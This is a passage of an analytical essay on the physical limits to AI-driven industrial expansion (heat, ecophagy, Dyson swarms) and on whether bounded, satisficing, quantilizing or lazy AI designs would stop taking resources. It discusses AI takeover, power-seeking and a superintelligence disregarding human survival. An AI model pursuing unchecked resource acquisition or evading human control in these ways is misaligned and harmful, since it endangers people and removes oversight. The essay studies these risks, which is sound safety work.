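Metal ores get poorer as more is mined. Typical copper ore, for example, was 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines means mining about as much again. An economy ten times as large would need ore with about 0.15% copper, close to the point where copper stops forming its own minerals and extraction takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, and mining is a small part of the economy, so poorer metal ores would lower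 the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil is a harder limit, because the remaining reserves are too small to build an economy five times as large as today's. There is much more coal, but burning it on that scale would wreck the climate. An economy running on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at about 0.45 per year at the costs expected for 2030. This estimate is optimistic, because four hours of storage would not power a factory overnight.

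Consumption, in the last row, has the largest effect in the table and is the only factor that depends on what people want. An expanding mind with no people to support could avoid it.

### Getting there, and whether anyone would

The American economy couldn't grow this fast immediately, because it produces too many services and too few machine tools. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates the quickest route from the present mix of output to the fastest-growing one without letting living standards fall. He uses energy production as a proxy for the size of the economy. If people save half of output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

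He also finds that tearing down existing buildings and reusing the parts would save a few months at most. Much of the existing stock is housing, which is of little use for building factories, and most of the rest is already used to make things people need. So in its early years an expanding industry would have little reason to take our houses apart for materials, though it might still have a use for the land they stand on.

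One commenter doubted that anyone could double the production of advanced chips every year, since chipmaking is extremely complex and new capacity is slow to build. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. But he admitted he hadn't looked into it in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his broader industry categories. The commenter thought such a bottleneck might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first. This is a weakness of the method, because input-output tables measure how much an industry buys, and a part that accounts for 0.1% of spending can still stop production if only one company knows how to make it.

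Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine broader arguments against growth of this kind, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, answers several of them. If machines could do all but one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Slow adoption would delay the growth rather than prevent it. A ban would have to hold in every country, including those that could get rich by breaking it.

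Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown such growth to be possible, but thinks he has said very little about how likely it is. That is fair, because the von Neumann rate is by definition a maximum, and governments, investors and voters rarely try to maximize the output of machine tools. But the objection is weaker for a mind that already wants to expand and that nobody can stop, because the maximum is a reasonable guide to what such a mind would aim for.

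### From a year to a few weeks

So far, the robots have used methods designed for human workers. In the third part of the series, Binder lets them choose among methods that American industry uses now or has used since 1947. Offices and driver's cabs disappear. Cheap machines that wear out quickly replace durable ones, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built today will soon be a negligible part of the total. Some older methods also come back, because engineers have spent decades adding machinery to save labour, which is no longer worthwhile once labour is cheap. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

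As growth speeds up, delays become more costly. Suppose that each unit of equipment produces b units of new equipment a year, and that new equipment sits idle for τ years before it starts work. The growth rate then satisfies

g = b e^(−gτ)

With b at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the growth rate g is about 0.94. Doubling b to 3 raises g only to 1.45, because the delay now takes up a larger share of each doubling time. The economy could double in weeks only if it could build factories that quickly.

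Davidson and Hadshar think doublings in days or weeks may eventually be possible, though they call their work a rough research note. The first steps they describe agree with Binder's. AI would begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and double in number in about a year. One reason for the one-year estimate is that American manufacturers produce about half the value of their equipment each year, which suggests a doubling in two years. Running factories day and night under better management would shorten that.

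Davidson and Hadshar base their case for much faster doublings partly on learning. In many industries, costs halve after total production has doubled a few times, and the growth rate of robots would double each time their cost halved. They expect this to happen after every one to five doublings of the robot population. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total, the three after that nine months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into six years, which is impossible, so some physical limit has to end the series.

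Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10¹⁴ robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. If the learning trend continued that far, the doubling time would fall to a few days on their cautious assumption and a few hours on their middle one. But nobody has seen a learning trend for a complex machine hold over a billionfold increase, and Davidson and Hadshar note that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly and limit overall growth.

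They also compare robots with animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so something with a brain can copy itself that quickly. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because flies eat fruit, in which plants have already stored carbon and energy in a form flies can digest. A robot factory has to start with ore, and it also has to manufacture computer chips.

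Energy offers a more direct check. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, it takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they return that energy. With today's technology this takes about a year and a half, counting all the equipment behind the panels. Binder has also sketched a system of plastic-film panels that need to last only one year, with iron-air batteries and long transmission lines. He estimates that its energy supply could double in ten days to a month, even counting the factories and the delays.

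This supports Davidson and Hadshar's figure of weeks, but only for energy. The panels need a type of cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and a catalyst for the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film, and Binder thinks they could be the slower part.

### Why heat is the first ceiling

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power, and almost all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Any extra heat warms the surface until the Earth radiates that heat away too. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, adding a fraction f to the Earth's heat input multiplies its surface temperature, measured from absolute zero, by about (1 + f)^(1/4).

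Suppose that energy use doubles along with industry at Binder's rate of 0.788 per year, and that the energy comes from fusion, fission or fuel.

| Doublings | Years | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 5 | 1,300 | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 9 | 8 | 10,000 | 9% | 6 °C |
| 12.6 | 11 | 120,000 | 100% | 54 °C |

The true warming would probably be greater, since warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Two more doublings would take less than two years and heat the surface to more than 150 °C.

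Heat is the first limit in the sense that nothing can substitute for getting rid of it. A mind that runs short of copper can use aluminium, and one that runs out of oil can build reactors. More efficient machines would do more work with each joule, but the joule would still become heat. Even a mind that didn't care that the heat was killing us would care about its own processors, which are harder to cool on a hot planet, so it would have a reason to move its industry into space.

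Sunlight that already falls on the Earth would have become heat anyway. A solar panel sends some of that energy through a machine first, and it adds heat only where it is darker than the ground beneath it, as it would be on pale sand. Power beamed down from collectors in space does add heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

An industry that used only local sunlight could therefore grow large without overheating the planet, but it would run out of land. If panels of the kind Binder describes covered all the world's land, the climate might still be tolerable, but no fields or forests would be left. The panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, which is 300 times what we use now. Reaching that output would take a little over eight doublings, or about seven years at a growth rate of 0.788 and thirteen at the slower rate for solar panels and batteries.

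### Machines that feed on living matter

Some writers on nanotechnology have imagined a much faster disaster, often called "grey goo", in which microscopic machines eat the living world and turn it into copies of themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated how quickly this could happen. "Ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem.

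Living things would suit such machines better than rock. Diamond-like machinery needs carbon, which makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but about 0.03% of the Earth's crust. The machines could also burn living matter for energy, while ordinary rock contains too little usable energy to run them.

Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to convert matter by copying itself would have about 70 million atoms. With two arms, each placing a million molecules a second, it might copy itself in about 100 seconds, while the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. Starting from one machine, about 109 doublings would use up all the carbon in living things, which could take roughly 10,000 seconds, or three hours.

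He then considered what would slow the conversion, and heat was again the most important limit. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would take about a month to reach the whole planet, but releasing them at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur might make each copy take up to 41 times as long, at least for the designs he considered.

Breaking living matter down and building machines from it would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram. There are about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so the total is 5 × 10²³ joules. The faster the machines work, the hotter the Earth must become to radiate this away:

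t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here t is the time the last doubling takes, E is the heat released, R is the Earth's radius and T is its surface temperature. P is the sunlight the Earth receives, ε measures how well its surface radiates, and σ is a physical constant. If the machines warm the Earth by 4 °C, the process takes about 20 months. If they heat it to the boiling point of water, the last doubling takes about 12 days.

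Heat accounts for the entire difference between three hours and 20 months, a factor of about 5,000. If the machines kept the average temperature below 27 °C, they would reach the heat limit after consuming only 0.001% of living matter. The last 17 doublings would then take another seven months, even though each machine could still copy itself in 100 seconds.

Freitas's figure of 20 months may be too long. He counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, but less than a quarter of that mass would end up as machines. Counting only the finished machines would bring the time below five months. Eric Drexler, whose designs Freitas used, thought assembly might in theory release a thousandth as much heat, but nobody has a design that would achieve this. Freitas concluded that we would have time to notice the warming and respond. He also thought such machines were very unlikely to arise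 by accident because they would be so hard to design, but this is less reassuring if a superintelligence is deliberately designing them.

### Mercury and the Sun

In space, machines can shed heat through as much radiator surface as they can build. They could also draw on the Sun's whole output, which is about 20 trillion times the power humanity uses. To catch most of it, they would need a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun.

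Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to build a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the sun, from the planet Mercury, as a first step towards sending probes to other galaxies. They assume that each collector turns a third of the sunlight it catches into useful power. A tenth of that power launches more material off the planet, and the rest goes to mining, refining and losses. They also assume that it takes five years to turn mined material into working collectors, and that half of Mercury's mass ends up in them. Each new collector adds power for launching more material, so the power supply grows exponentially. Under these assumptions, taking Mercury apart would take 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

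People on Earth would see little warning in the sky. How much sunlight they lose depends on the total area of the collectors, and most of that area appears in the last few doublings. The Sun would look normal for about 27 years and fade by a few percent in the 28th. Nearly all the remaining light would disappear in the final two or three years, unless the builders left a gap for the Earth. By then, anyone trying to stop the builders would face an industry with far more power than all of humanity.

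Other proposals are slower or smaller. IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm* reports an estimate that dismantling Mercury would take 174 years if the builders invested less energy at the start. *Review and Viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes a swarm around Mars that could match the world's 2019 power use of 18.35 terawatts within fifty years. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would collect trillions of times more power.

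Much of the spread comes from differences in doubling time. A colony weighing a million tonnes would need about 48 doublings to match the mass of Mercury. This takes 42 years at Binder's rate and four years at one doubling a month. Neither figure accounts for heat. Lifting all of Mercury's matter out of the planet's gravity requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, according to IFLScience. If most of this happens in four years, the launchers need about 10²² watts. If even 1% of that became heat at the surface, Mercury would reach roughly 2,000 °C and its rock would melt.

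Armstrong and Sandberg allow for much larger losses than 1%, so the builders would have to do most of the refining elsewhere or accept a slower finish. The builders could also start with asteroids, which have more surface for their mass and hardly any gravity. The final four years are therefore the least convincing part of the schedule. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the pseudonymous critic thequantummilkman calls the plan a good example of exploratory engineering, the study of machines that may be physically possible but that nobody can build yet. Such work can show that a project is consistent with the known laws of physics, but it is a poor guide to when the project would happen.

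*On Eating the Sun* goes further and argues that advanced AI would take the Sun itself apart, probably within 10,000 years. The Sun contains almost all the mass within four light-years of us. According to a limit that the physicist Seth Lloyd derived, a computer's maximum number of calculations per second is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. A computer that wastes very little power would therefore need the Sun's matter more than its light. If many AIs were competing, each would want the material before its rivals got it. A single AI in charge might be more reluctant to take a step so hard to reverse, but the essay argues that it would go ahead anyway, since it could later turn the machines it had built into different ones.

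The essay gives a motive but doesn't describe a method. Lifting half of the Sun's mass out of its gravity would take more energy than the Sun gives off in ten million years, so doing it in 10,000 years would require at least a thousand times the Sun's present power. Fusing less than a thousandth of the hydrogen would supply enough energy to lift the rest, but the machinery would have to survive handling that much power. We also can't infer from a limit on computers how many calculations a mind would want to do, and a mind with no use for so many would have no reason to start.

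### What already exists

The mines, factories and power stations in Binder's model already exist, as do records of what they use, but its workforce of AI systems and robots does not. He wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were not yet close to doing everything a human worker can, although robots could already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. No group of machines has built a copy of itself from raw materials without human help. Achieving this requires better control of machinery that engineers largely know how to build. Plastic-film solar power would also need cells and catalysts that so far work only in laboratories or for short periods.

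Nobody has built even a simple version of what the other steps require. No machine can turn a forest into diamond, and there are no mines on Mercury. Lifting matter from the Sun is even further off.

People and forests would be in danger even without those later steps. Once machines can run all of industry, about eight doublings would be enough to cover the land with solar panels, using equipment much like today's. Whether a mind would go that far depends on whether it still wants more after the first few doublings.

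## Minds that would stop or turn inward

A *satiable goal* is one that an agent can fully meet, after which more resources add nothing. Getting enough oxygen is an example. A diver whose air supply fails will do almost anything to reach the surface, but once there, the diver stops worrying about oxygen and doesn't stockpile it. A mind that had only goals like this might let its industry double a few times and then stop expanding it.

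An AI could have such a goal if, for example, it wanted only for a grader to give its work a high score. Its developers could satisfy that goal with very few resources, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that they consider doing so, because refusing would needlessly give the AI a reason to work against them. But the essay calls this "not an indefinitely scalable solution", because it would no longer be enough once such AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity.

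Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a superintelligence would ever be satisfied. On If Anyone Builds It, the website of their 2025 book, they give the example of someone who needs only a fixed amount of oxygen but would always like to make the world a little better, and so never runs out of uses for resources. Similarly, an AI might be able to meet 99 of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and want the rest of the universe for the hundredth. The more varied its goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can always use more resources.

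A single simple goal could have the same effect. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. After painting it, the AI could spend more energy on checking that the car is red and on defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue, because it can always be slightly more certain and its defences can always be stronger.

### What one more unit costs

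Whether the AI would take a planet for the sake of the car depends on what it loses by doing so. Let R be the resources it has spent on checking and guarding the car, and suppose that the chance of the car being red and safe is

U(R) = 1 − exp(−R/k)

If k is the price of one security camera, each camera cuts the remaining doubt to about 37% of what it was, so one camera leaves 37% and seven leave 0.09%. The goal is bounded because U can't exceed 1. But U never reaches 1, so if resources cost nothing, the AI will always have a reason to add another camera.

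Now suppose that each unit of resources costs the AI an amount c, measured on the same scale as U. It stops when the next unit would help exactly as much as it costs:

(1/k) exp(−R/k) = c, so R = k ln(1/(kc))

If kc is 1 or more, the AI doesn't start. With k = 1 and c = 0.001, it stops at about 6.9 units, leaving a 0.1% chance of failure.

So a bounded goal makes an agent stop only if something also counts against taking more. With this formula, a tiny penalty is enough, but other bounded goals lead the AI to take more. If U(R) = R/(R + k), doubt shrinks much more slowly, and the AI stops at √(k/c) − k. The table compares the two formulas for k = 1.

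| Cost per unit | Units taken if doubt shrinks quickly | Units taken if doubt shrinks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 31 |
| 0.000001 | 14 | 999 |
| 10⁻¹² | 28 | 1 million |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

An agent might have a reason not to take resources if doing so would require effort or risk a fight, or if it values what it would be taking. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, spare resources have no value of their own, so an agent loses nothing by using them.

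Bostrom's self-copying probes make stopping harder, because the agent has to launch only the first one. A small change in how much utility the AI loses by launching it could decide whether the AI uses a garage or a galaxy. Suppose the AI already has seven cameras, which leave a doubt of about 0.0009. If launching a probe reduced its utility by 0.001, the AI would not launch it. If the loss were 0.0005, the AI would launch the probe and take everything its descendants could reach, since using more matter would then involve no further loss.

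Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI that could be fully satisfied might be dangerous. Satisfying it might take a whole solar system. If it took several, the AI would still begin on Earth, where digging up the planet is the most straightforward way to start. It might also fear that humans would build a rival superintelligence. The first two points apply only to an AI with very large needs, and one that was content with a single power plant could leave nearly all of the Earth alone. A modest AI could also fear a rival, but that would be a reason to stop humans from building one, which might not require using our atoms.

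### Choosing what is good enough

Most people looking for a flat take the first one that is cheap enough and close enough to work. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing* in 1956. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold, even if a better plan exists. The AI with the red car has a bounded goal, but it isn't a satisficer, because it still looks for the best plan.

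Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the plan to dismantle Mercury, pointed out a problem with satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer that wants an expected total of nine paperclips is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten, and it doesn't recount them obsessively. But one easy way for it to reach its target is to rewrite itself as a maximizer, since a maximizer can be expected to make at least as many paperclips as a satisficer would.

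A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its goal only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected total is only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

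Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, but his argument doesn't support quite so strong a claim. Outside special cases like Sally's, becoming a maximizer is only one of many acceptable plans, such as ordering a box of paperclips. The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which plan to choose, so how dangerous one is depends on how it breaks ties, and one that took the simplest plan it found might well order the box.

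A satisficer that breaks ties at random looks worse. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* shows that the theorems about keeping options open also apply to such satisficers. In one of its examples, Pac-Man can turn left and die, or turn right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and Pac-Man, as a satisficer, picks at random among those worth at least 5. In the two of the six possible orders where death is worth 0, he survives for certain. In the other four, he has an even chance of surviving. Overall he survives two times in three, as often as a maximizer would.

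He would also survive two times in three if he ignored the values and picked an outcome at random. The result therefore arises because two of the three outcomes involve survival, and Thorstad's objection to counting states applies here too. Still, the result shows that accepting less than the best is no protection if most of the acceptable plans are dangerous.

The threshold is also hard to define. An agent that wants an expected total of nine paperclips would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ of them, even though it would almost certainly produce none. We could avoid this by not counting paperclips beyond the ninth, but then the expected total reaches nine only if success is certain, so the agent goes back to checking and guarding forever.

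Another commenter suggested a target with an upper limit. The agent would score 1 if the expected number of paperclips was between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. It would refuse to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* develops a related idea, in which an agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. These designs give the agent a reason to avoid exceeding the target, but no reason to limit anything else, such as the number of spare factories it builds to make exactly nine paperclips.

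### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed a design that handles ties differently. The design, called a *q-quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a typical person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the result is a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

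Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which is to release self-copying factories. If that plan makes the most paperclips, a maximizer will always choose it. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the ten best plans, so it chooses the factories one time in ten, compared with one time in 1,000 for the person.

A q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as the person whose choices form its base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of letting the person choose, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. If the person would do something catastrophic once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would do it at most once in ten million.

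This also deals with Armstrong's worry. If people rarely hand their decisions to a maximizer, a quantilizer based on their behavior will rarely do so either. Becoming a maximizer is a good way to reach a threshold but, as MIRI notes, it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize.

Ryan Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* (2019) why the random choice matters. An agent that instead scored each action on a combination of usefulness and normality, and took the one with the highest score, would always choose a single action, and all of the hidden harm might be in that one. No strategy offers a better guarantee than quantilizing if the things the designers left out can only make an action worse. If those things could be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, as Carey thinks is realistic for a fully autonomous agent with general tasks, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

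The risks also add up. A quantilizer that makes a million decisions, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe, has about a 10% chance of causing one. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Quantilization* describes them as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

How much matter a quantilizer would take depends largely on its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that if all possible plans are equally likely, quantilizers have the same tendency to keep options open as maximizers. If the base distribution consists of human actions, the quantilizer would be very unlikely to dismantle Mercury, since nobody does that. But people do open mines and clear forests, so a quantilizer that ran a timber company would probably keep felling trees.

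### Deadlines, bounded tasks and laziness

In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI could be like a screwdriver, which doesn't go on turning screws after you put it down. Such an AI would have a *bounded task*. It would do what someone asked, take no initiative beyond that, and stop.

A deadline is one way to set a bound. Suppose it is Monday, and an AI cares only about how many paperclips exist at noon on Friday. A factory that takes a year to repay its cost is useless to it, so it would have no reason to start the industrial expansion that Binder describes, in which each doubling takes months. It could still benefit from Freitas's microscopic machines, which might copy themselves in 100 seconds. How short a deadline must be to prevent expansion therefore depends on how fast the available machines are. The AI would also have a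 reason to seize existing money, computers and steel, since this is quicker than producing more.

A deadline restrains an agent in a way that impatience may not. Bostrom's impatient agent cares about the distant future once it arrives, so it could still want to launch a probe just beforehand. An AI that cares about nothing after Friday would never launch a probe to achieve something on Saturday. For the same reason, it wouldn't mind if self-copying machines it had released on Thursday were still spreading a year later. Commenters on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* noticed the same problem with satisficers. A satisficer might build helpers to gather resources, then leave them running after it reaches its target.

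*Laziness in AI* suggests another approach, in which an AI tries to use little energy, or little computation when planning, so that it prefers modest and simple plans. This deliberately builds the term c from the formula into the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can we just make it lazy?* that a very lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant would do so. The servant might then do everything we hoped the lazy mind wouldn't bother to do.

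A lazy mind would want a tireless servant only if it didn't mind the servant's effort. Its designers could try to prevent this by making it dislike all energy use on its behalf, whoever did the work. They would then have to define "on its behalf" well enough to cover copies, successors, hired humans and machines that nobody has invented yet. A commenter on Armstrong's post called it "very tricky" to write a rule against unleashing a maximizer "or something similar", and this definition looks about as hard to write.

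Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that laziness would last. They argue that many people who seem lazy compete hard for resources in board games, and that most of them have never had the chance to make a billion dollars without effort. Developers could penalize an AI during training whenever it did more than a problem required, but in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* they predict that this would be only "a surface patch". They expect that an AI capable enough to cure cancer would lose its restraint if it went on to modify itself, mainly because pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable plan than pushing it a little and never building anything that pushes harder. They describe this as a recurring lesson of past research, but they don't cite an experiment or a proof. They also make a more straightforward commercial argument, that customers will usually pay more for an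 AI that works hard.

### Minds without a single goal

The designs discussed so far all rank outcomes or plans on a single scale. Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses biology to argue against such a scale. Evolution has given animals many partly independent mechanisms for judging what is good for them. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Nothing in the animal adds these judgements up. Hungry people eat without restraint and remember their diet later. A person walking confidently through a forest may turn and run at the crack of a twig. Heylighen thinks this rivalry between values prevents any one of them from going to extremes.

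He also argues that a mind with one overriding goal could never finish planning. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, and outside chess the possibilities are unlimited. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust, software bugs and countless other problems. It would also have to consider how its solutions interact, since replacing wood with metal stops termites, but metal can rust.

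This is a good argument against perfect maximizers, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit nobody could build, but it doesn't show that a single-minded agent would be ineffective. Chess programs can't examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet they beat every human player. Similarly, a mining company can dig up a valley without first listing everything that might go wrong.

Heylighen then argues that large language models have no goals of their own, only those their users supply, and are active only while they process an input. If someone asked such a model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it would suggest machinery and materials. It would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in the human writing it learned from makes that a plausible next step. This argument is more reassuring about plans no human would write down than about plans people propose all the time,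 such as building another mine or another thousand square kilometres of solar panels. An AI also doesn't need a goal of its own to expand if a user asks it for something open-ended.

Heylighen and Yudkowsky and Soares all expect advanced minds to have many messy goals. Heylighen thinks the goals will restrain one another, while Yudkowsky and Soares think at least one will be insatiable. Who is right depends on how the goals combine. If a mind adds up how well it is doing on each goal, one insatiable goal is enough to make it want more. Goals that conflict with expansion would act as the cost c, much as Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing banks, but a mind could have many goals without having any that conflict with expansion.

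### Turning inward

A mind might also keep growing without taking new territory. In the futurist John Smart's version of this idea, the *transcension hypothesis*, advanced intelligence everywhere may move into smaller and denser forms of computing, with richer inner lives, instead of spreading among the stars. At the physical limit, it would live in something like a black hole. Smart cites speculation that civilizations in such places could contact one another almost instantly.

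Smart bases this on an analogy with living things. Evolution is unpredictable, but embryos of the same species develop predictably into similar adults. If the universe also develops, civilizations that begin very differently might all mature in the same direction. One commenter objected that Smart was mistaking the effects of culture for development. A more basic difficulty is that we know embryos develop predictably because we have watched many of them, but we have never watched a civilization reach maturity. Smart points out that the most complex networks on Earth have become denser, and computer chips are an example. But as chips shrank, people also built far more of them, along with the factories and power stations they needed.

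Inward growth would not necessarily spare the home planet, because a dense object can contain a great deal of matter in a small space. A black hole with the mass of the Earth would be less than two centimetres across. If a civilization put its whole planet into one, distant astronomers might see no expansion, but nothing that lived on the planet would remain. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of explanations for the apparent absence of aliens, notes that such a transformation might look catastrophic from outside.

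Advanced minds might also stay at home for economic reasons. If computing per kilogram doubled every two years, it would double 21 times in the 42 years that a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes to reach the nearest star. A mind that stayed at home could then run about two million times as many copies of itself on the same mass of hardware. A second solar system seems to offer little by comparison, and communicating with it would be slow. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than we do, a message sent ten light-years would seem to take ten million years to arrive.

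But the doublings have to end. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* mentions, in a different context, that miniaturization runs into quantum effects as parts approach the size of atoms. In theory, a computer that never erased anything could use almost no energy per step, but it would need more and more memory, and therefore matter, to store what it learned. When the easy improvements run out, the obvious way to keep growing is to use more matter.

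Efficiency also makes matter more useful. After 21 doublings of computing per kilogram, a tonne of rock could support two million times as many minds as before, so a mind that wanted as many copies as possible would have a much stronger reason to use the rock. If it wanted to avoid long delays, it would want matter close by, because even a signal from the Moon takes more than a second, which would feel like two weeks to the fast mind. Such a mind would therefore have more reason to use the ground under its computer, even if it left distant stars alone for a while.

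*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a civilization might turn inward, keeping most of its activity in efficient local centres, and still send probes and archives that need few resources to nearby stars as a precaution. It also describes the aestivation hypothesis, that civilizations might wait until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Critics have questioned the physics and how much a civilization would lose by waiting. Even if the hypothesis is right, such a civilization would only be postponing its use of resources, and it might want to stop others from using them in the meantime.

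### Enough energy for everyone

Some civilizations might settle at a sustainable size. Ravi Kopparapu of NASA and colleagues (2024) considered a world of 30 billion people, nearly four times today's population, all with a high standard of living. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, they found that solar power could supply everyone while using much less energy than the sunlight reaching the planet. Kopparapu concluded that civilizations may not feel compelled to spread across the galaxy, though they might still settle nearby star systems.

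A rough calculation supports the first part. If each person used 10 kilowatts, about as much as an American does now, 30 billion people would need 300 terawatts. Solar panels on all the world's land could yield about 6,000 terawatts by the estimate given earlier, so these people would need to cover about 5% of it. That is a lot of land, but fields and forests could survive.

The calculation assumes that each person's energy use stops rising. One commenter on Centauri Dreams doubted this because the very rich use far more energy than everyone else and other people try to catch up. Another expected dissident groups to keep leaving for new star systems even if most people were content. If they did, the people who stayed might not matter much in the long run.

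A bigger problem is that the calculation is about people. The human population may level off because many couples want only one or two children, and one person can enjoy only so much food, heating and travel. A commenter pointed out that AI's energy demand can grow even when the population is stable. A digital mind might value having more copies of itself, and each copy would need its own power. If each copy used 100 watts, the 5,700 terawatts that Kopparapu's civilization leaves unused would run 57 trillion of them, and the panels would then cover all the land.

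## Minds that care about what is already there

A mind that wants to keep expanding might still leave the Earth alone if it cared about something here. How much it would have to care depends on how much it would give up by sparing the Earth, which is easier to estimate than how much it would care.

### The price of the Earth

The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth catches only the light that falls on a disc as wide as the planet. If r is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, its share of the Sun's output is

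πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The builders of a Dyson swarm could let this light through by leaving a gap, but the gap would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. Every collector that crossed the line between the Earth and the Sun would have to turn edge-on or move aside. It would be simpler to keep clear the whole band that this line sweeps through in a year. Just inside the Earth's orbit, the band takes up r/d of the sky around the Sun, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is 94,000 times as much light.

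These figures are too low for collectors near Mercury. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, so at Mercury's distance the light heading for the Earth is still spread over a wide area. A band left open so that the collectors never shaded the Earth would take up about 0.7% of the sky as seen from the Sun. The builders could avoid most of this loss by catching all the light and sending the Earth its share with mirrors or lamps.

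A mind that spared the Earth may lose more by giving up its matter and industry than by giving up its sunlight. The Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, which is five million times its share of the sunlight. It also has the mines and factories, which make it the easiest place to start. As an earlier table showed, the heat from fuel or fusion would warm the Earth by about 0.8 °C after six doublings of industry and by 6 °C after nine. A mind that wanted people to survive might stop at six and grow in space from then on. If it would otherwise have stayed for all nine, it would start in space three doublings behind, which is three months of growth if industry doubles every month and more than two and a half years at Binder's rate.

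A mind that wants other galaxies would lose some of them by delaying, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that keeping people alive would delay the mind's spread by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the mind could eventually reach.

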